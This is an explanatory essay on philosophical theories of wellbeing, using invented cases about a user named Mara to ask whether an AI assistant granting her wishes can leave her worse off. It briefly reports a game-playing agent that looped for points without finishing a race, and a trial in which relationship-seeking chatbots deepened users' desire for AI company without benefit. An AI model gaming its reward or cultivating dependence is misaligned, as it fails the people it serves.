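# Theories of wellbeing and whether getting what one wants can leave one worse off

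## What it means to get what one wants and be worse off

In philosophy, wellbeing is what is good in itself for a person, and theories of wellbeing try to say what that is. Some philosophers hold that it is pleasure, some that it is getting what one wants, and some that things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them. The disagreement matters for AI assistants because they act on people's wishes. On most theories, a fulfilled wish is not always a benefit, so an assistant that correctly fulfilled a person's wishes could still leave that person worse off.

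In an invented case, the mistaken move, Mara wants a post abroad and asks an AI assistant to help her win it. The assistant prepares her application and coaches her for the interview, and she gets the job. But she is wrong about what life there will be like. On a made-up scale, her desire for the post has a strength of 8. Over the following years, she has other desires, with a total strength of 15, that go unfulfilled but would have been fulfilled if she had stayed. Her balance of pleasure over pain is 5, but it would have been 20 if she had stayed. The assistant made no error about what she wanted, yet its help seems to have made her life worse. If so, an assistant can harm the person it serves by doing what that person wants.

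### Wellbeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes wellbeing (also called welfare) as how well a person's life is going for that person. Something can be good without being good for a particular person or thing. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, for example, is good, but it is not good for the painting. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but that leaves open whether it was good for the donor. Everyday talk of wellbeing is mostly about health, which is at most one part of it. Wellbeing also differs from a cheerful mood, since a person can have a happy week in the middle of a life that is going badly.

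Some philosophers doubt that we need the notion of wellbeing. G.E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" adds nothing to "good", because calling pleasure good for me can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my getting it is good. T.M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that people seldom need the idea, since someone who listens to music because she enjoys it need not add that enjoyment improves her wellbeing. The encyclopedia entry replies to Moore that his analysis leaves out that this kind of value is good for individuals. One of its replies to Scanlon is the example of a highly paid job many miles from one's friends and family, which requires a person to weigh one component of her wellbeing against another. Mara faces nearly the same choice, and it is hard to see what she would be deliberating about if she had no notion of how each life would go for her.

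Something can also be useful to a person without being good in itself, as Mara's salary is useful because of what she can buy with it. Harms differ in the same way. Pain is bad in itself, while smoking is bad because of what it may cause, an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley that *Harm as negative prudential value* takes up. A harm in one respect also need not be a harm on the whole. If a rescuer breaks your leg while saving your life, Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, counts the broken leg as a harm in one respect and the rescue as probably a benefit overall. Every job has bad days, so the interesting question about Mara is whether her job harms her on the whole.

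### Worse off than what?

We can't always tell whether something has made a person worse off by comparing how they are doing now with how they were doing before. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness and whose mother secretly wants him to stay ill. She gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse than he was before the drug, but she has plainly harmed him, because he would have recovered without it.

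Most philosophers of harm therefore compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In Carlson's standard statement of this view, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. By this test Mara's level of pleasure in the year before she left is irrelevant. What counts is the 20 she would have had by staying, set against the 5 she got. The comparison also has to cover the whole period in question, since an exciting first month abroad is compatible with a bad decade. (Some philosophers think the order of events matters as well as the total, so that a life that improves is better than one that declines by the same amount.)

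The comparative view has well-known problems. In Carlson's example, you punch a man and break his nose, but if you had not, he would have been hit with a baseball bat and injured even more. The comparative view implies that your punch benefits him, and many people find this plainly false. But this is an objection to the view as a definition of "harm". The man is still better off than he would have been without the punch. We need only this kind of comparison to answer whether getting what one wants can leave one worse off, provided that the alternative is clear.

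When an assistant grants a wish, it may not be clear what would have happened otherwise. Had Mara's assistant refused, she might have stayed at home, or she might have used another service and landed in a worse job. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which applies the comparative view to the decisions of AI systems, addresses this by measuring harm against a specified default action. In Mara's case the natural baseline is that her wish goes unfulfilled and she stays. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh, whose argument appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), goes further. He holds that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without it. An invented case avoids this difficulty because its author can stipulate the life that would otherwise have followed. Nobody can observe that life for a real user,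 so any figure for it is at best an estimate.

### Four things a person may want

A desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. The two never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever learning of it. His desire is fulfilled, though he feels nothing. Parfit does not think the cure makes his life go better, which is a difficulty for some desire theories. A person can also feel satisfied while a desire goes unfulfilled, like a man who wants not to be deceived and wrongly believes that nobody is deceiving him. This matters for assistants because a user's being pleased is evidence of satisfaction, and only indirect evidence of anything else,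 including whether the user's desire was fulfilled.

"What Mara wants" is ambiguous in another way, between at least four things:

- the words of her request, for example "Get me that post"
- the intention behind the words, which includes a good deal that she leaves unsaid, such as that the assistant should not forge her references
- the desire that the request serves, which is to have that job in that country, the application being only a means to it
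- what she would want if she knew how each life would turn out, which in the mistaken move is to stay

These correspond roughly to some of the goals for AI systems that Gabriel distinguishes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). An assistant may meet one of these goals but not the others.

King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and he gets what he asked for, which is not what he really wanted. Gabriel takes the story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a warning against excessive literalism. Gabriel also describes an artificial agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. The agent looped in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race.

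A servant who understood what Midas meant would have spared him, but Mara's assistant already understood her perfectly well. Understanding her better would have changed nothing, because she really did want what she asked for. Gabriel allows for this kind of failure too, since a person's intention may be irrational or misinformed even when she expresses it clearly. To do better by Mara, the assistant would have had to give her information that changed her mind, or act on something other than her actual desire.

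### The argument

Much work on AI safety aims at systems that do what people want. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Paul Christiano used the term "intent alignment" to mean that an AI is trying to do what its user wants it to do. An assistant that sends Mara's application to the wrong office by mistake may still be intent aligned, because the definition concerns what the assistant is trying to do. An assistant's principal is the person it acts for. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, uses the word more widely, to cover Anthropic and businesses that build on Claude as well as users. Mara is the only principal in her cases.

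With these terms the argument from the mistaken move is short:

1. The assistant does what its principal wants.
2. The principal ends with less wellbeing than she would have had if the wish had gone unfulfilled.
3. Therefore, serving a person's wants and serving her wellbeing can part.

One possible case in which premises 1 and 2 are both true is enough to establish the conclusion. How often such cases occur is a separate, empirical question.

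In the mistaken move, Premise 1 holds if "wants" refers to the desire Mara actually has, but not if it refers to what she would want with full information, since the informed Mara would have stayed. Someone could therefore resist the argument by saying that a properly aligned assistant serves informed wants. This position is reasonable, but its drawback is that such an assistant must sometimes decline to act on its principal's actual wishes. It also makes no difference when the principal is already fully informed.

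Premise 2 is harder to establish than it looks, because the fact that Mara's pleasure is 5 when it might have been 20 shows that she has less wellbeing only if wellbeing is pleasure, or if pleasure is a large enough part of it. Formal definitions of harm do not settle what wellbeing is. *Counterfactual harm* compares outcomes by expected utility, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's "counterfactual harm gap" as the expected increase in utility had the AI taken a default decision instead of the one it is considering. Utility in that definition is a variable that equals 0 or 1, and the paper assumes that experiments can track it. The variable could stand for pleasure, fulfilled desire or friendship without changing the mathematics.

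*Harm as negative prudential value* makes the general point that judging someone to be worse off relies on some view of what being well off consists in. It proposes dropping the comparison and defining harm by what has negative value for a person from her own perspective. That may be a better definition of harm, but deciding whether Mara's life went worse than it would have gone at home still requires a theory of wellbeing.

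### The theories and two further cases

Philosophers usually follow Parfit and sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is what would make his life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want the good things or want to avoid the bad ones. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated.

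The division, however, does not separate the question of which things are good for people from the question of why they are good. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, calls answers to the first question "enumerative" theories and answers to the second "explanatory" theories. Fletcher compares them with the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the divine-command theory, which explains what makes an act wrong. In Fletcher's view, hedonism and objective-list theories are lists, and hedonism is a list with one item. A desire theory is an explanation of why things are good for a person, which is that she wants them. Two philosophers can therefore agree that something is bad for Mara and disagree about why. In Parfit's example, a desire theorist thinks that being deceived is bad for people because they do not want to be, while an objective-list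 theorist thinks that people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them. If someone stopped minding being deceived, the desire theorist would lose this reason for thinking it bad for them, but the objective-list theorist would not.

Mara's mistaken move does little to show such differences, because she loses both pleasure and the fulfilment of later desires. Two more invented cases show them more clearly.

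In the contented withdrawal case, Mara asks an assistant to keep her company in the evenings, and it does. Her pleasure rises. Her friendships end and she stops learning, but she also stops wanting friends, so more of her desires are fulfilled than otherwise would be. She would have objected to this future if she had been fully informed beforehand, but she doesn't object to it afterwards, even when fully informed.

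In the case of the knowing gift, Mara has an assistant spend her savings on a stranger's medical treatment. She has all the relevant information and makes no mistake. Later desires of her own go unfulfilled because she no longer has the money, and she has less pleasure than if she had kept it.

| | Mistaken move | Contented withdrawal | Knowing gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Mara wants | A post abroad | Evening company from the assistant | To pay for a stranger's treatment |
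| Desires | One of strength 8 fulfilled; later ones totalling 15 unfulfilled | Net fulfilment of 12 (otherwise 7) | One of strength 10 fulfilled; later ones totalling 14 unfulfilled |
| Balance of pleasure | 5 (otherwise 20) | 26 (otherwise 20) | 12 (otherwise 20) |

These numbers are made up to keep the facts of each case fixed while the theory of wellbeing changes. Desire and pleasure are on separate scales, so adding their figures together would be meaningless. The table has no row for friendship or learning because there is no agreed way to put a figure on them. Fletcher includes friendship and achievement in his own list of goods but leaves open how much each item counts against the others.

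## Hedonism: wellbeing as the balance of pleasure over pain

Hedonism is the theory that a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. Hedonists count anything enjoyable as pleasure, including reading a good novel or solving a problem as well as eating and sex, and they count grief and boredom as pain. On this view, friends and money contribute to a person's wellbeing only through the enjoyment they bring or the suffering they prevent. The theory goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, and its best-known modern defenders are the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill.

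Philosophers also use the word "hedonism" for the claim that people always pursue whatever they expect to give them the most pleasure. A hedonist about wellbeing need not believe this. In the example of the knowing gift, Mara knows she is giving up pleasure. Her choice is hard to reconcile with the claim about motives, but it is consistent with hedonism about wellbeing.

### The case for hedonism and Bentham's sum

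Roger Crisp, a hedonist who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing, gives a simple case for the theory. What is good for someone should have some connection with what seems good to her, and pleasure seems good to most people. It is also hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoyed it. If a man had loyal friends and knew a great deal but never enjoyed either, a hedonist would doubt that they had done him any good.

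According to Bentham, the value of a pleasure depends mainly on its intensity and duration. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply intensity by duration, count pains as negative, and add up the results. Suppose Mara travels for an hour in the rain to see her friends, at an intensity of −1, and then has three hours of good company at +4. Her evening comes to (−1 × 1) + (4 × 3) = 11. If she had stayed at home and chatted with an assistant for four hours at +3, it would have come to 12. The quiet evening is slightly better for her, even though no moment of it is as good as the time with her friends. To compare two whole lives, one would do the same sum for every experience in each.

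Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a kind of sensation, but eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo don't seem to have any one sensation in common. Crisp suggests that pleasures, like colours, may differ greatly and still be of one kind. The philosopher Fred Feldman instead treats pleasure as the attitude of being pleased about something, which a person can have without any particular sensation.

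A more serious problem is that a faint pleasure can outweigh any other if it lasts long enough. Crisp imagines a soul who must choose between eighty years of very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can be as long as the soul likes. If the pleasure in the human life has an average intensity of 5, that life is worth 400. An oyster whose pleasure has an intensity of 0.01 would overtake it after 40,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some accept that a long enough oyster life would be better.

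Mill's solution was to judge pleasures by their quality as well as their intensity and duration. He held that some pleasures are by nature more valuable than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds will choose the higher ones. Critics have long replied that this abandons hedonism. If the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is better because it is nobler rather than more pleasant, then something besides pleasantness makes a life go well. A hedonist could say that nobility makes the experience more pleasant, but Crisp wonders why Mill did not just count nobility as a good.

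### Wanting something and enjoying it

If wellbeing is pleasure, a fulfilled wish can easily leave someone worse off. Mara wants the post before she has it, but she finds out only afterwards whether she enjoys it. People often mispredict what they will enjoy, and research on the brain suggests that wanting and enjoying can diverge even when people make no such mistake.

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how experiments on rats changed this view. To measure how much a rat enjoyed a taste, Kent Berridge and colleagues watched its face, since rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain areas no longer ate, drank or pursued any other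 reward, but they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more but showed no sign of enjoying it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, also give normal ratings of how much they like milkshakes.

In a more extreme experiment, rats sought out something that hurt them. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) first produced this behaviour in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, and Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated it with further controls in *Wanting what hurts*. They used a virus to make neurons in the rats' central amygdala, a region involved in motivation, respond to light. They then put each rat in a chamber with an electrified metal rod. Whenever the rat came within two centimetres of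 the rod, a laser activated the neurons. Control rats received a virus that did not make their neurons respond to the laser.

The control rats got about three shocks on the first day and fewer than one on the third. Rats with light-sensitive neurons of all types got about 16 on the first day and 13 on the third. They also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod about 12 times in a 20-minute session.

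The shocks apparently still hurt, because the rats often flinched, and the number of shocks fell to three when the researchers turned the laser off on the fourth day. Liking the laser does not explain the behaviour either. Some rats never worked for the laser when the researchers offered it alone, but the rod attracted them about as strongly as it did the others. Any rat could also have had the laser without the shocks by sitting beside the rod without touching it, but none did.

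It is less clear how much this tells us about Mara. Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have "wanted" the rod and not the shocks. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge uses "wanting" in quotation marks for a craving set off by cues, and wanting without them for a desire with a goal that a person can state. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose too small to feel, while insisting that the button was worthless. Mara's desire for the post is very different, since she has thought about it and can say what she wants.

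The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls also disagrees with Berridge's interpretation. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he calls the separation of wanting and liking "apparent" and argues that the same goal accounts for both the effort to get a reward and the emotion on getting it. But even if Berridge is wrong about dopamine, it is enough for a hedonist that people sometimes want things they don't enjoy, or want things more than they enjoy them.

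A trial with AI companions found a similar pattern in people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model to be more or less "relationship-seeking", for example by having it joke, express feelings and talk about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Over the same period, participants became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also made people more inclined to seek AI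 companionship in future, though four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

These ratings do not measure Bentham's balance of pleasure over pain, because a conversation can be engaging without being especially pleasant. The increase in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Still, the results show that people's growing desire for an assistant's company is poor evidence that they enjoy it more.

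The discussion so far treats pleasure as separate from wanting. But if enjoyable experiences have no sensation in common, a pleasure might instead just be an experience that a person wants to continue. Crisp points out that hedonism then becomes hard to distinguish from a desire theory. On this view, nobody could enjoy an experience without wanting it to continue, but a person could still get what she wanted and not enjoy it. The desires that make an experience pleasant are about that experience while it lasts, whereas Mara's desire came earlier and was for a job. She can get the job and then spend years wishing that each working day would end.

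### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he introduced in 1974, is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she is really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. Nozick revised the story in 1989, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers this version because it concerns the rest of a person's life. Once connected, she forgets that she chose the machine. Everyone else can have one too, so she need not stay behind to help them. Nozick thought that most people would refuse. The argument against hedonism runs:

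1. If hedonism is true, a life on the machine is better for a person than a real life with less pleasure.
2. Most people, asked to ignore their responsibilities to others, would still choose the real life.
3. The best explanation of their choice is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that it is good for them in itself.
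5. Therefore, something other than pleasure is good for people, and hedonism is false.

Premise 4 is not logically necessary, since a majority can value something that has no value in itself. But most of the recent debate has been about premises 2 and 3. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the objections to both: people's answers change greatly with details that should not matter, and a majority no longer chooses reality in cleaner versions of the story.

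*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality when given Nozick's original scenario. However, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction.

Others may have refused because they prefer things to stay as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. Students imagined learning that they had been living on a machine and could now leave. Only 3 of 24 chose reality when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, compared with half of another 24 when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The prison result proves little, since even someone who values reality might not want to spend it in a cell. The Monaco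 result is harder for Nozick to explain. But the reversed story has its own bias, because participants now imagine being used to life on the machine.

To avoid favouring either option, Weijers made up a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life on a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine. Asked what would be best for Boris, 54.5% of 77 students chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's scenario. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 12 points of the difference to evening out Boris's past, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions, so attachment to the status quo is only part of the explanation.

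In newer experiments that Weijers also describes, 42% of 140 American adults said that they should accept a place on a machine. The figure was 68% in a group of 101 who learned that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own. Many of the people who refuse may therefore care less about reality itself than about the real people in it. That would weaken Nozick's interpretation, but it wouldn't help hedonism much, because the machine would supply all the pleasures of those people's company.

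Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris would have far more pleasure on the machine. Someone could think that reality is good for him and still choose the machine because the extra pleasure outweighs that good. Rowland therefore changed the story so that the two lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it a serious mistake not to let participants answer that the lives were equally good, and adds that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality when they lose nothing by doing so. Rowland has a fair reply to the objection about the missing option. Only one of the 73 participants wrote that the choice made no difference, and most explained that reality matters in itself. So the study is decent evidence that most people are not hedonists, but it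 doesn't measure how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

A different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. In Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, participants made choices for other people whose beliefs differed from the truth. Only 22% treated a person's welfare as entirely a matter of what that person believed, while 42% treated it as independent of belief and 29% cared about both belief and truth. De Brigard still holds the opposing view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), citing virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

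Crisp defends hedonism without relying on surveys. He argues that a hedonist can admit that people value reality for its own sake and explain why this is useful to them. Someone who keeps checking whether she is enjoying a game cannot become absorbed in it, and so enjoys it less. People who care about novels and friends for their own sake will probably get more pleasure from them than people who treat them as sources of pleasure. So even if hedonism is true, we should expect people to hold beliefs that conflict with it.

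This shows that someone can accept that people have this intuition about the machine and remain a hedonist. It doesn't give non-hedonists a reason to abandon the intuition, since people might instead believe that friendship is good in itself because it is. Crisp calls such disagreements stand-offs, and thinks that philosophers are wrong to dismiss hedonism after considering the machine only briefly.

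### Mara's three cases

A hedonist counts only the figures for pleasure. By that measure, the mistaken move leaves Mara worse off by 15, and the knowing gift leaves her worse off by 8, even counting any satisfaction she takes in helping the stranger. This verdict doesn't count against her generosity. Nor does it depend on whether she made the gift knowingly, because information affects a hedonist's verdict only if it changes how much she enjoys her life.

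For a hedonist, the contented withdrawal benefits Mara by 6, because her pleasure is 26 instead of 20. She has lost her friends and stopped learning, yet a hedonist has to say that her life has gone better. Losing her friends doesn't reduce the benefit, except through its effect on her pleasure, which the 26 already includes. Critics consider this result as bad for hedonism as the experience machine, and in one way worse, because the case is far more realistic.

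Mill might disagree with Bentham here. If the pleasures of friendship and learning are higher in quality, 20 with them could be worth more than 26 without them. Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism in which pleasure is worth more when what a person is pleased about is true. That would lower the value of a life on the experience machine but would not obviously change the verdict on Mara, who knows she is talking to an assistant.

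A hedonist who stays with Bentham can answer that the critics are reacting to a different case. In real life, people who withdraw from their friends often become lonely, and the company that replaces those friends may lose its appeal, as it began to do in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. We therefore have good reason to be suspicious of such lives, and we remain suspicious even when someone stipulates a 26. Some evidence also suggests that people object less to artificial pleasure when it doesn't cut them off from the real world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that when Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%.

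The hedonist can also point out that if someone took away Mara's evenings with the assistant and gave her back her old life, she would enjoy it less and would not thank them. A critic who says the change would be for her own sake has to say what she would gain. An objective-list theorist can answer that she would gain friendship and knowledge. Many people find that answer satisfactory, which is a problem for the hedonist.

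### What a hedonistic assistant would track

An assistant that took hedonism as its guide to Mara's wellbeing would try to estimate how pleasant her life would be over the years if it granted a request and if it did not. It would use her requests and her ratings of the assistant only as evidence for this estimate. Kirk and colleagues found that short-term ratings overestimate how engaging people will find a relationship-seeking model later on, so an assistant that relied on first-week ratings would make systematic errors. Constantly asking her how much she was enjoying herself would not solve the problem, since the questions could spoil the enjoyment.

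Such an assistant would object to the move abroad if it could foresee how little she would enjoy it. It would have no objection on her behalf to the contented withdrawal, and might even encourage it, but would object if her evenings became dull and she kept asking for them. It would warn her that the knowing gift would make her own life less pleasant, which she already knows. Hedonism about wellbeing does not settle whether the assistant should then do as she asks.

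## Actual-desire theory: wellbeing as getting what one in fact wants

According to the actual-desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she in fact wants, whether or not she enjoys it. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric and confused. Parfit, who borrows the example from the philosopher James Griffin, grants that euphoria is the more pleasant state. Bentham would have to say that Freud chose the worse state, but a desire theorist can say that his life went better because it went as he preferred.

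### The case for the theory

Desire theorists doubt that something could benefit a person who is completely indifferent to it and always will be, much as hedonists doubt that it could benefit someone who never enjoyed it. In the best-known statement of this idea, *Facts and Values*, Peter Railton (1986) held that whatever is good in itself for someone must connect with "what he would find in some degree compelling or attractive" if he were rational and aware. He called any other view of a person's good "intolerably alienated". Philosophers now call this requirement the resonance constraint. It seems to count against the claim that fine opera is good in itself for a man who finds it tedious.

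The constraint doesn't by itself establish the actual-desire theory. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo notes that many philosophers think Railton's sentence expresses something true but disagree about what it requires. Fanciullo argues that hedonists should accept it too. Railton's proviso also allows a theory on which the desires that matter are those a person would have if she knew more.

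Another argument appeals to respect for each person's own standard. The economist John Harsanyi called this "preference autonomy". He wrote that in judging what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". If Mara cares more about solitude or truth than about pleasure, nobody else is in a position to tell her that her good lies in pleasure. Economists did not always think this way. The philosopher Chris Heathwood recounts in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that in 1920 A.C. Pigou took welfare to be a state of mind and used what people would pay for things as an indirect measure of it. Later economists dropped the state of mind and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself.

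Desire theorists can also explain why the goods that other theories list seem good. Nearly everyone wants friends and knowledge, and it is no longer obvious that these would benefit someone who had no interest in them. The theory can easily accommodate pleasure if pleasure is an experience that a person wants to be having. If pleasure is instead a particular feeling, Heathwood doubts that it would be good for someone who was indifferent to it. The theory also gives a simple account of the experience machine, because people want to write a great novel, and someone floating in a tank only seems to have written one.

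The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects, following Aristotle, that actual-desire theory gets the order of explanation wrong. People want to write great novels because they think such novels are worth writing, and wanting to write them does not make them worthwhile. This objection is serious for novels but less convincing for a preference for coffee over tea. Few coffee drinkers think that coffee is the worthier drink, and it does seem to be the better choice for them because they want it.

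### Adding up the desires in a life

A theory that counted only a person's present desires would have absurd results. The encyclopedia's example is a boy so angry with his mother for forbidding a nightclub that he wants, at that moment, to shoot himself. Desire theorists therefore usually consider a whole life. On the summative version of the theory, which Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out and defends against a common objection, each fulfilled desire is worth as much as the desire is strong, and each frustrated desire counts against the life by the same measure:

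**Wellbeing = total strength of fulfilled intrinsic desires − total strength of frustrated intrinsic desires**

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* gives the example of someone who plants tulips and wants them to survive the winter. If they survive, her life goes better in proportion to how much she wanted them to.

In the mistaken move, the sums for Mara are:

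| | She gets the post | She stays |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for the post (strength 8) | +8 | −8 |
| Later desires (total strength 15) | −15 | +15 |
| Total | −7 | +7 |

She is 14 worse off for getting what she wanted. The direction of the result does not depend on giving frustrated desires a negative value, which is open to debate. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what the bad thing corresponding to desire satisfaction is. If frustrated desires counted for nothing, the post would come to 8 and staying to 15, and staying would still be better. (The knowing gift is a loss too, at −4 against +4, although Mara understands exactly what she is doing.)

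A theory on which wellbeing is getting what one wants can still count against granting Mara's wish, because the desires she will have in five years are hers as much as the one she has today. Harsanyi's principle makes her preferences the standard for her wellbeing, but her latest request is not necessarily the best guide to them.

In a 1971 economics textbook, D.M. Winch assumed that a person counts as better off in whatever position she has chosen. Mara chose the post, so on this assumption she cannot be worse off in it. The assumption makes welfare easy to measure, but as Heathwood (2019) remarks in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, that is no evidence that it is true.

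### Three ways a fulfilled wish can harm

On the summative version, a person can get what she wished for and be worse off because:

- she wanted it only as a means to something else, which never came about
- getting it frustrates other desires that she already has
- getting it frustrates desires that she comes to have later

Heathwood's example of a failed means is a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. It snows, but she has to cancel her trip. The snow does her no good, because the theory counts only intrinsic desires. It does her no harm either, but fulfilling many wishes requires giving something up. If she had asked an assistant to buy her a non-refundable ski pass, she would have lost the money and gained nothing. Likewise, if Mara wanted the post only for the sake of a promotion that never came, the 8 would no longer count in either column, leaving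 −15 abroad and +15 at home.

Heathwood has since come to doubt that only intrinsic desires count toward wellbeing. If a father badly wants to see top marks on his son's school report and then sees them, this seems good for him, even if he wants the marks only for what they will lead to. If that is right, satisfying some desires for a means is good for a person in itself. It could still leave the person worse off overall if its other effects were bad enough.

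In Heathwood's cherry pie example, a man craves a slice of pie but doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The problem is that eating the pie conflicts with other desires he already has. Many philosophers take such cases to refute the actual-desire theory, since it seems to imply that eating the pie benefits him. Griffin called the objection "overwhelming".

Heathwood replies that "good for him" can mean good in itself or good on the whole. Something is good in itself for a person if a life that contains it is better than an otherwise identical life without it. Whether it is good on the whole also depends on its consequences. Eating the slice of pie is good in itself for the man, because he badly wants it, but bad on the whole, because the illness will frustrate his desires to feel well, to go hiking and so on. The theory implies both claims, and both seem right.

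Heathwood uses the example of a thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river to show that the wish itself is not at fault. Until he falls ill, the man is better off than if he had stayed thirsty. Drinking is a bad idea only because of what happens next. The harm does not require ignorance, either. Someone who avoids the dentist because he dreads the drill may know that he will have toothache later, and his sum still comes out worse.

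This is a good reply to the pie objection, but it works only because the illness frustrates desires. If something made a person's life worse without frustrating any of her desires, the theory could not count it as a harm.

Mara's mistaken move harms her mostly through desires she comes to have later. To count these, a theorist has to decide which desires to use in judging a life she might have led but did not. Parfit imagines staying home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and being glad of it all evening. He might have been equally glad of the party if he had gone. If we used only the desires he actually ends up with, each evening would have been better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit's solution is to judge each alternative by the desires he would have in it. If he would be very glad to have stayed in but only mildly glad to have gone out, staying in is better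 for him.

### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit has a famous objection to adding up desires in this way. He offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. The injection brings no pleasure. You will always have enough of the drug, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

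Suppose that each morning's desire has a strength of 6, and that your wish not to be an addict counts for 1 a day. On the summative version, you then gain 5 a day, or 1,825 a year, so Parfit makes you much better off by making you an addict. He finds this implausible, and most people would presumably turn down the offer.

His own solution is the global version, which counts only desires about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would rather not be an addict, and this preference already takes the morning injections into account, so your desires for them don't count separately. One objection is that some people, such as those who live from day to day, may have no such preferences, and animals presumably have none, yet their lives can go well or badly. It is also unclear why a global desire should always prevail. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What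 Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, imagines someone whose severe religious upbringing left her with an aversion to certain innocent pleasures that she regularly enjoys. If she can't get rid of the aversion, it seems better for her to enjoy the pleasures and put up with it.

Another proposal is to count only the desires that a person wants to have. This excludes the addict's cravings, but Parfit points out that it excludes too much. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If the desire doesn't count, the proposal implies that great pain is not bad for him, which is absurd.

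Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "want". In one sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other, she wants only what she finds appealing and can look forward to with some enthusiasm. He argues that only the second kind matters for wellbeing. Parfit's addict seems to reach for the syringe without any enthusiasm, much like the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless. His injections would then be worth nothing to him, and the 1,825 would no longer count toward his wellbeing.

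One might object that this, too, excludes too much. If a being wants things only in the sense of trying to get them, and it plays chess to win, then winning still seems good for it. Heathwood thinks people have this intuition because they picture Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. He argues that a being that wouldn't mind losing at all doesn't benefit from winning, just as the chess computer Deep Blue didn't.

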